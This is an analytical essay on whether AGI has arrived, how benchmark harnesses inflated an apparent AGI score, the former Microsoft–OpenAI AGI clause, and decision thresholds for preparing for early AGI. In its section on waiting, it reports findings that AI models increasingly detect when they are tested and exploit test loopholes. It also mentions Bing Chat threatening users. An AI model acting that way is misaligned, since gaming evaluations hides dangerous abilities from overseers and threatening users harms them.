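A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for researchers in the field, tried to supply the missing evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". So the Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing.

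To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something its designers can't explain by how they built it. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to be able to do the jobs people are paid for. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

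The scores OpenAI did report were uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. Within days, OpenAI also announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. The Society argued that a company's achievements across several systems don't all belong to any one of them, so if AGI is supposed to be a single system, combining the best results of four systems doesn't show that it exists.

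Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle worlds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for these two leading models of the spring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different *harnesses*, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

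Memory made a large difference. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many launch reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the previous model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%.

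There is a good case for counting the score the model got when it could remember what it had just been thinking, since a person in the same situation would remember too. But ARC Prize writes that a future AGI should be able to solve these worlds on the standard harness. On that view, a perfect score doesn't prove that a system is AGI, but 62.7% is a reason to think that it isn't.

ARC Prize concludes that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a top score wouldn't be proof of AGI. It also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to go on needing far more trial and error than people. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.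 The foundation's remaining reservation is that the test's worlds are small and predictable, with goals fixed in advance, unlike most of real life.

By mid-November ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, close behind GPT-6.2's perfect score. If a score that high had been the threshold for AGI, three companies would have built it within about ten weeks of each other. Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, cleared every level with a harness written by Nvidia but scored only 30.2% without it.

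### The contract that needed an answer

For years, a great deal of money for Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", and OpenAI's non-profit board would reportedly decide when AGI had been achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened next.

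The first attempt to define the term was financial. The Information reported in 2024 that, under the 2023 agreement, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could check that, but it has little to do with intelligence. A simple but very popular shopping assistant might meet the definition, while a machine that cured cancer and gave the cure away would not. OpenAI was also far from the $100 billion figure. Kahn reports that it burned through $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion and didn't expect to break even until 2030.

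Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so early, according to Fortune (2025), since a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month added an independent panel of experts, who would have to verify any declaration. Three things depended on their verdict:

- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
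- So would its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology.
- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what definition they would use. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. But under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit, however far its technology advances. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI published the same terms. The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

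OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to define AGI and the legal resources to do it. They tried a board's judgment, then a sum of money, then a panel, and finally settled on a date. That change also affects how much weight to give Brockman's remarks. In early 2025, similar words from OpenAI's president could have started a dispute over billions. By September 2026, they no longer affected what his company owed Microsoft. This removes one reason to distrust them, but it also means he had little to lose by being wrong.

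### Three answers

Chen and colleagues make the most careful case that AGI has arrived. They argue that we judge other people by their behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Several philosophers criticized this case in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because an enormous look-up table with a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test while understanding nothing. He also rejected the comparison with people, because we know that a human brain produced their behaviour, and he considers that relevant evidence rather than prejudice.

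He may be right about intelligence, but his objection matters less for planning, because a look-up table that could do most people's jobs would disrupt the world as much as a machine that understood the work.

Other objections matter more. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with a standard of almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, but later call it biased to require a body, even though controlling a body is one of the things people do. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals and adapting to pursue them. Chen and colleagues grant that current models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. An oracle might be extremely intelligent but unable to run the café in Stockholm on its own.

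They also argue that needing vast amounts of data to learn doesn't make a system less intelligent, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true in chess, but an employer would still prefer the one who learned faster, because the job keeps changing.

Chen and colleagues have a good argument that AI has met the standard they chose. They deliberately left out reliability, quick learning and profit, which they think industry has wrongly built into the idea of AGI. Anyone who said that machines wouldn't do most of the world's work by 2030 can therefore accept the whole *Nature* article without changing their mind.

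People who deny that AGI has arrived have given reasons of very mixed quality. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This claim is at least testable, but like Chollet's stopping point it may set too strict a standard, because people might still find such things long after AI had changed the world.

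Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use in the early 2000s, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. Since AGI needs only to match people, this counts against Astra being AGI only if he can also do important things that Astra can't. He does think it lacks a creative spark.

Comparing AI with people across a wide range of abilities is a sounder approach. In March researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ten faculties to measure, including memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and suggested that AGI would at least have to match the median adult on all ten. They found that current models were ahead of most people on some and far behind on others. Earlier, a team that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had used a well-educated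 adult as the standard and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%. Both assessments predate Astra, but researchers could repeat them on any new model.

Forrester thinks that AGI has arrived at a low level and that critics are now raising the threshold. It cites Marcus, who helped develop the Hendrycks definition but responded to Huang with ten tasks from a bet. Several of those tasks look to Forrester more like superintelligence. If the definition was good enough in 2025, Marcus should explain why it no longer is. But Forrester's complaint doesn't help Huang, who offered no definition.

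A third group rejects the question. The reply to the *Nature* article in *Turing cycles* (2026) finds mistakes in the argument but argues that the bigger problem is asking about AGI at all. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. She pointed out that OpenAI's charter makes AGI depend on which work is "economically valuable", which varies with wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Under that definition, a change in labour law could make a machine AGI or stop it from being AGI.

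Sam Altman also belongs to this group, at least some of the time. He recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though his company had used it for a decade in its mission and contracts. The Decoder reports that he and his chief scientist want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" at that point. This alternative isn't obviously better, because it is also vague and they would choose its meaning after seeing what they had built.

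### A threshold without an edge

Johnson's objection is a good reason not to give a yes-or-no verdict on Astra, but the concept of AGI can still be useful. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord compares AGI to a layer of cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers can plan for the cloud from a distance, and they bring ropes because they know they won't see far inside it. The haze thickens gradually as they climb, so no single step takes them into the cloud, yet at some point they are clearly in it, and later they are clearly above it. The concept of AGI is likewise most useful from a distance and least useful in the haze. Writing in early 2026, Ord would have set the bar for AGI higher than the *Nature* article did, but he thought it was already debatable whether we were inside the cloud.

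The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a similar point with the example of a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no sharp edge, but a driver leaving Chicago doesn't need one to know which way to go. An hour from the coast, the name "Bay Area" is no longer much help, and the driver has to choose a town.

In 2015 it made sense to ask when AGI would come, but by late 2026 it makes more sense to ask about particular milestones, several of which have already come up.

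| Standard | Who uses it | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended command of language | Agüera y Arcas | Yes, by 2023 |
| Expert-level performance in several fields | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| At least the median adult's level in ten mental faculties | The DeepMind researchers | Not in March, before Astra |
| Systems able to earn $100 billion in profits | Reportedly, the 2023 Microsoft contract | No |
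| Complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Patel | No |
| Half of all people permanently unemployable, or a change as large | Ord | No |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas gets his early date by separating generality from ability. He told Musser that the first large language models were barely articulate but already general. Ord's standard is much more demanding because he wants it for planning. He chose the point after which the world will have changed so much that the change is likely to disrupt any plan still in progress.

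Some philosophers handle vague words by asking whether a statement is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. "He is bald" is true on all of them for a man with no hair, false on all of them for a man with a full head of it, and true on only some of them for many men in between. A claim such as "no AGI before 2027" likewise has three possible outcomes. It survives if none of the reasonable standards for AGI has been met by then, and it is refuted if all of them have. If only some have been met, the claim is true on some readings and false on others, and more evidence about the machines won't change that. People can still disagree about which standards are reasonable, but that is a narrower disagreement.

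By the standards in the table, AGI is in that middle state now and could stay there for a long time. If AI met the most lenient standard in 2023 and meets the strictest in 2040, both "AGI is here" and "AGI is not here" will have had respectable defenders for seventeen years. A refutation that nobody disputes would have to wait until AI meets the strictest standard, in the last row of the table.

Particular claims can be falsified much sooner, as long as the people who made them say which standard they meant. Someone who said in 2022 that there would be no AGI before 2027 was wrong by February 2026 if they meant Chen and colleagues' standard, but is almost certainly right if they meant Patel's, since less than a month of 2026 is left.

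## How likely must early AGI be before preparing for it is worthwhile?

Planners can decide whether to prepare for early AGI without settling whether it is near. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because losing an uninsured house would cost them far more than the insurance. A planner likewise needs to know how probable early AGI must be for preparing to be the better choice on average, and that probability can be well below 50%.

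### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science call the underlying problem *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, quotes the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. Scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory can pass a batch of belt buckles after checking a few, but a drug company should be much surer that its product contains no poison. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an unstoppable chain reaction.

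One reply is that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, and leave the decision to someone who can weigh the consequences. This works fairly well for AGI, since a forecaster can say 10% and a minister can decide whether that is enough to justify preparing. But forecasters also make many smaller judgments before they reach that number. The philosopher Heather Douglas's *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000) illustrates this kind of judgment with studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks condemning a harmless chemical, and not counting them risks missing a dangerous one.

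The more harm a possibility would do, the more improbable it must be before people can reasonably ignore it. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion research, quotes Douglas's example of emergency rooms, which accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) applies the principle to scientists who dismiss unconventional warnings of catastrophe too quickly, and argues that the principle needs a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

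"We should prepare for AGI by 2030" doesn't imply "AGI will arrive by 2030", though people on both sides often hear it that way. Similarly, a doctor can keep a patient overnight without believing that the patient is having a heart attack.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives in the period that a preparation would cover, and *C* the cost of preparing. *L* is the loss if AGI arrives and nobody has prepared (earlier it stood for lead time), and *f* is the fraction of that loss that the preparation would avert. The expected costs are then:

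without preparing: pL

with preparing: C + p(1 − f)L

Preparing is cheaper if the second is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p > C / (fL)

Suppose a safety standard costs $1 billion, early AGI would do $100 billion of damage without it, and the standard would prevent a fifth of that damage. The standard is worth its cost if the probability of early AGI is above 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%.

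| Loss if unprepared | Fraction averted | Prepare if AGI is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 50% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | Never worthwhile |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 5% |

*Thresholds for a preparation that costs $1 billion.*

The second row has the same stakes as the first, but the preparation is a tenth as effective, so AGI has to be ten times as likely for the preparation to be worthwhile. This means someone who thinks AGI is quite likely but doubts that anybody knows how to prepare for it can sensibly oppose the same spending that someone with much longer timelines supports.

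Preparation is rarely all or nothing. If a second billion dollars would prevent only a further 4% of the damage, it is worth spending only if the chance of early AGI is at least 1 / (0.04 × 100), or 25%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should spend the first billion but not the second. Many disagreements about timelines are therefore about how much to spend, and only people near a threshold disagree about whether to spend at all.

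Preparation can be useful even if AGI doesn't come. If $0.8 billion of the standard's cost would pay for itself anyway, for example by catching faults in ordinary software, only the other $0.2 billion needs AGI to justify it, and the threshold falls from 5% to 1%.

The obvious weakness is that nobody knows these numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls the lack of reliable risk estimates the main limitation of any rule like this. Companies know what their systems can do, governments know more about who might misuse them, and neither has all the information needed. People also have a reason to produce a low estimate when a high one would block something they want.

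The formula still helps to show where people disagree. Suppose reasonable people put p anywhere from 5% to 40%, f from 5% to 30% and L from $50 billion to $1 trillion. The preparation then saves about $0.1 billion on average at the low end of each range and $120 billion at the high end. If it costs $1 billion, it could be worthwhile or not, depending on which values are right. The size of the loss contributes most to the uncertainty, yet public debate is mostly about the date.

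*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to releasing an AI model. In its example, a regulator is initially undecided about whether a model is safe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, the test results then have to favour safety by 100 to 1. If an unsafe model would do harm in one test out of 100, this takes at least 915 tests without any harm, which is within reach of existing practice. If it would do harm in only one test out of 10,000, the number rises to 92,097, which is out of reach.

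That regulator can order more tests, but for AGI the equivalent of a test is a year that passes without it, so we can get more of this evidence only by waiting.

### What "near" means to a planner

Because preparations take time, p has to cover the years until they are finished. Suppose the standard takes five years to write and enforce. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year thinks there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that it will arrive before a standard started today is ready. For a forecaster who says 1% a year, the chance is 4.9%.

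If AGI arrives that soon, it will probably arrive before the standard is ready whatever the government decides today, so today's decision matters for the years afterwards. If a government that doesn't start now reconsiders in five years, waiting leaves years six to ten without a standard. The two forecasters give AGI a 17.5% and a 4.7% chance of arriving in those years. With a threshold of 5%, the government would start now on the first forecast and narrowly decide to wait on the second. With a threshold of 2%, it would start now on either forecast, so it wouldn't need to know which forecaster is right.

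Frequent reviews can make delay look better than it is. Waiting one year leaves only year six uncovered, and even the first forecaster gives AGI a 3.9% chance of arriving then. That is below the 5% threshold, so waiting one more year can always look reasonable. But if the government means to build the standard eventually, a year's delay only postpones the cost. At an interest rate of 5%, that saves about $0.05 billion, so the threshold for a one-year delay is 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%. Even the second forecaster's figure for year six, 0.95%, is well above that.

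For planning, AGI is near if the probability that it arrives within the lead time of the preparation in question is above the threshold. AGI in 2040 is therefore near for someone negotiating a treaty that will take fifteen years, but not for someone drawing up a list of emergency contacts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose forecast for AGI in a strict sense was 2050, also gave it roughly a 20% chance by 2039. So even an expert whose median is decades away should treat AGI as near when planning anything that takes thirteen years and has a threshold below 20%.

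### The case for waiting

There is a respectable economic argument for waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is irreversible, so if people will learn more about the land's value later, leaving it alone for now can be the better choice even when development looks slightly more profitable today. The extra value of keeping the choice open is a kind of *option value*.

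Money spent on a safety standard also can't be recovered, so a government might gain by waiting to learn more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in the years the same standard covers, in which case the standard saves $20 billion.

| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Start now | 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 billion |
| Wait, learn for certain whether AGI is coming, and lose nothing by the delay | 0.1 × (20 − 1) = $1.9 billion |
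| Wait and learn for certain, but a late standard works half as well | 0.1 × (10 − 1) = $0.9 billion |
| Learn only when AGI arrives | 0 |

Waiting is best only if the answer comes early and could change the decision. If a year of news could move its estimate only from 10% to 15% or 8%, the government would gain nothing by waiting, because it would prepare at any estimate above 5%.

Evidence about AI doesn't necessarily become clearer with time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that AI models had become more likely to tell when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. While a government waits for better tests, AI systems may become harder to test.

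Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that waiting for certainty about AGI is usually a bad choice, because the uncertainty probably won't go away until AGI is upon us, when only hasty and blunt responses will be left. He expects many ministers who hear that experts disagree to pick whichever credible date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt.

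Arrow and Fisher's argument also applies to AI development. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A legislature can repeal a rule, though rules tend to become permanent. So when publishing a model is harder to undo than delaying it, option value favours delay. Barnett would answer that delay also does irreversible harm, because he expects AGI to save many lives and some people would die waiting for it. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, and the two sides disagree about which one that is.

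### The costs of preparing too much

Sarma and colleagues present the usual argument for planning on short timelines, then explain why they don't fully accept it. The argument is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, and everyone will see who failed to prepare. If it arrives in 2050, the apparent loss is some early spending on testing, monitoring and skilled staff, all of which are useful anyway.

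The harms of preparing too much for early AGI are easy to miss because they are spread out and come late. Complying with rules is harder for a start-up than for a large company. Restrictions on open-source AI could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly written ones could stop people from using AI to defend themselves against attacks. Some researchers will never begin projects that would have succeeded, and nobody can count those projects. Money spent on a speculative danger also isn't available for present ones.

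In the formula, these costs belong in C, which should include everything people give up, not only the budget. Rules can also reduce f. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that strict, broad rules in the United Kingdom might deny its citizens the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. The most capable systems mostly come from other countries, so even a good British rule might prevent only a small part of the harm. The paper also argues that doing nothing would leave people in Britain with few means of protecting themselves, and it recommends requirements that grow stricter with the computing power used to train a model. If a rule pushed development towards less careful companies, f would be negative, and the rule would not be worthwhile at any probability of AGI.

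Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are valuable whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends rules that would work in several possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to an acceleration. It cites a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that there is too little evidence to rule out any of these futures.

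This is good advice, but it doesn't address the hardest cases. If a preparation is worthwhile even without AGI, its threshold is zero, so justifying it doesn't require a forecast. Forecasts matter most for expensive measures that have no other use, such as halting the training of more capable models, and these are the measures people fight about.

Sarma and colleagues say that safety and security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability does far more harm than building testing facilities that turn out not to be needed. They would let policies on jobs respond to observed unemployment and wages, but these also need lead time. Retraining programmes and benefits that follow workers between jobs take years to legislate, so a government has to build them before it sees the layoffs. Sarma and colleagues concede that under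 the shortest timelines, many preparations wouldn't be ready in time. In that case f is small for slow measures, and the quick ones should come first.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The threshold formula can go wrong in a similar way to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should bet on God's existence even if they think it improbable, because the possible reward is infinite. Suppose unprepared AGI would cost a million times as much as preparing for it, and preparing would avert a fifth of that loss. The threshold is then 1 in 200,000, so someone who gives AGI a 1 in 100,000 chance should prepare. With a large enough loss, the formula justifies any expense, and Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending this way.

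The worry about acting on tiny probabilities is reasonable, but most arguments for preparing now don't depend on them. Ord, for example, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The worry applies more to people who care mostly about human extinction and think their own work has a minute chance of preventing it.

A useful check is to divide p, the probability of early AGI, by a thousand and see whether the recommendation changes. If someone would spend the same amount at 20% and at 0.02%, their argument doesn't depend on when AGI is coming, so no evidence about timelines could change their mind. They would also need to explain why the preparation couldn't make things worse, because when f, the effect of preparing, is a tiny guessed number, its sign is also a guess.

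Some people make the opposite mistake and treat ignorance as a reason to do nothing. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel era foresaw its effects, that every particular future for AI is a distant possibility, and that people should therefore "take the plunge". Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the fallacy as saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching, he wrote, listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make the chance of disaster 1%. Early in the Covid pandemic, doctors similarly said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

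Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He thinks someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But "AGI will arrive by 2030", "AGI will arrive in the 2030s" and "AGI will arrive later" can't all have a 50% chance, so the rule's answer depends on which statement someone considers first.

Cowen's argument works better as a claim about f than as a claim about p. If nobody in 1450 could have foreseen what printing would do, nobody could have known which precautions would help. Someone who believes AI is equally unpredictable might accept that AGI is probably near and still doubt that today's preparations would help. But anyone who declines to prepare is still using an estimate, because they are acting as if p were below C / (fL), even if they think p is meaningless.

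### The price of false alarms

If a government prepares for AGI at a 5% probability, there is a 95% chance that AGI won't arrive in the years it prepared for. Critics will then say the government was wrong, even though preparing may have been the right decision. Emergency rooms can withstand similar criticism for false alarms because people know that heart attacks happen, but nobody has seen AGI arrive.

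False alarms do harm if people stop listening to warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. If a false alarm about AGI in 2028 made the next government half as willing to act, later preparation might avert 10% of the loss instead of 20%, and the probability of AGI needed to justify that preparation would double from 5% to 10%.

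Ord fears that something like this will happen to people who worry about AI. If AGI arrives in 2035, he thinks, their ideas may by then seem discredited because so many years have passed without the effects they described. He advises them to be less willing to say things that would make their position look refuted if AGI takes a long time. Stating a probability helps, because someone who said "one in twenty" can fairly point out that they thought a false alarm was likely. A false alarm also does less damage if the preparation was useful anyway, as when a hospital trains more nurses for a pandemic that never comes.

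The risk of losing credibility is a reason to be careful about announcements, but a weaker reason to delay preparations that don't require alarming the public, such as hiring people who can test AI models.

### The dispute over evidence

The argument about premature rules has become a dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood the extra risk AI adds to existing computer systems. Academics led by Rishi Bommasani took the more moderate position that policies which commit a government heavily should require strong evidence of the risk.

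Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high bar for evidence can prevent people from gathering that evidence. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

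Casper and colleagues also showed that recent statements about AI closely resemble earlier ones about tobacco and climate change. They quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The resemblance doesn't show that a call for more research is wrong, since people also ask for more research when the evidence is poor. But it is a reason to check who benefits from the call, and Casper and colleagues noted that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to industry.

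Casper and colleagues' best idea is to separate two kinds of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, while *process* rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

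Process rules have a small C and are useful whenever AGI arrives, so the threshold for adopting them is low. But Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" beside the many large risks of AI. That compares C with L and leaves out p and f. Registration would avert harm only if officials learned something from it and acted on what they learned. The comparison also covers only one of the fifteen rules they list.

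The two sides have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as use it, and that governments should respond to disagreement among experts by generating evidence faster. An interview about the article, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, acknowledges that people have used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation. Both sides now support transparency, but they still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or release.

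Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Their report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, leans further towards acting early. It warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

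*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, asks governments to require more transparency from leading developers, along with reporting that generates evidence. Governments would then wait less time for the information that makes keeping their options open worthwhile. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches American regulators through public comments, points to a further obstacle, which is that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus on AI. A government that has promised to act once the experts agree would therefore also have to decide who could confirm that they do.

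## How should safety work be divided between early and late arrival?

People preparing for AGI have to choose what to do first. If AGI arrives in 2029, the useful work is whatever a few people can finish by then with existing methods. If it arrives in 2045, founding a research field or training students could achieve far more.

Only people working on safety now can help if AGI comes early, so one more person is a large share of the total effort. If it comes late, many others will have had time to help, so an extra person matters less. But that person's work can compound over the years, as students become teachers and small organisations grow.

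### Research now or more researchers later

Ord set out these considerations in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then find that another kind mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

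Other work is worth more the earlier people do it. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and finding out you are heading in the wrong direction helps most at the start. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. He was less sure about starting early on research that has to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

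He concluded that people should mostly plan, train and recruit first, and leave most specialist research until later. But this advice depended on how much time was left. The survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away, so by his reasoning more effort should go into specialist research.

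Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on the case for early arrival. He compared work for AI that comes "soon", within twenty years, with work for AI that comes "later", in the fifty years after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and an extra researcher is worth less the more others there will be:

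value of soon work / value of later work = (probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of soon work / relevance of later work) × (total later work / total soon work)

The relevance term accounts for work being better aimed when the problem is close. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked. By their median answers, AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive early as late, work on early arrival was 1.5 times as well aimed, and the late-arrival problem would eventually get 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if spent on early arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

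His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so someone who raises the total by 1% today also raises it by 1% in forty years. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already had, not on how many people will join later. The later problem had received about three times as much as the soon one, so work on the soon problem was about 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one.

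Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions. He concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other, with a weak case for doing more on AI that comes soon. The estimates vary too much to support a much stronger conclusion. The first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and about 150 with their highest.

### When the best split departs from the probabilities

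Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2040. A funder can pay for 100 researcher-years, and work for one date is useless for the other. Other people will do 50 researcher-years of work for the 2030 case and 400 for the 2040 case. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance of success in each case rises with the logarithm of the total work done for it.

The funder should keep moving money until an extra researcher-year is worth the same in both cases. If x is the amount spent on 2030, that happens when:

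0.2 / (50 + x) = 0.8 / (400 + 100 − x)

The solution is x = 60. The total work for 2030, including everyone else's, should be 20% of the 550 researcher-years, or 110. Other people are supplying only 50 of those, so the funder should spend 60% of its money on the 2030 case, even though that case has a probability of 20%.

| Chance of AGI in 2030 | Others' work for 2030 | Others' work for 2040 | Each unit spent on 2040 grows to | Best spending on 2030, out of 100 |
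|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 20% | 50 | 400 | 1 | 60 |
| 20% | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 400 | 1 | 5 |
| 30% | 50 | 400 | 1 | 100 |
| 20% | 50 | 400 | 2 | 20 |
| 20% | 50 | 400 | 4 | 0 |

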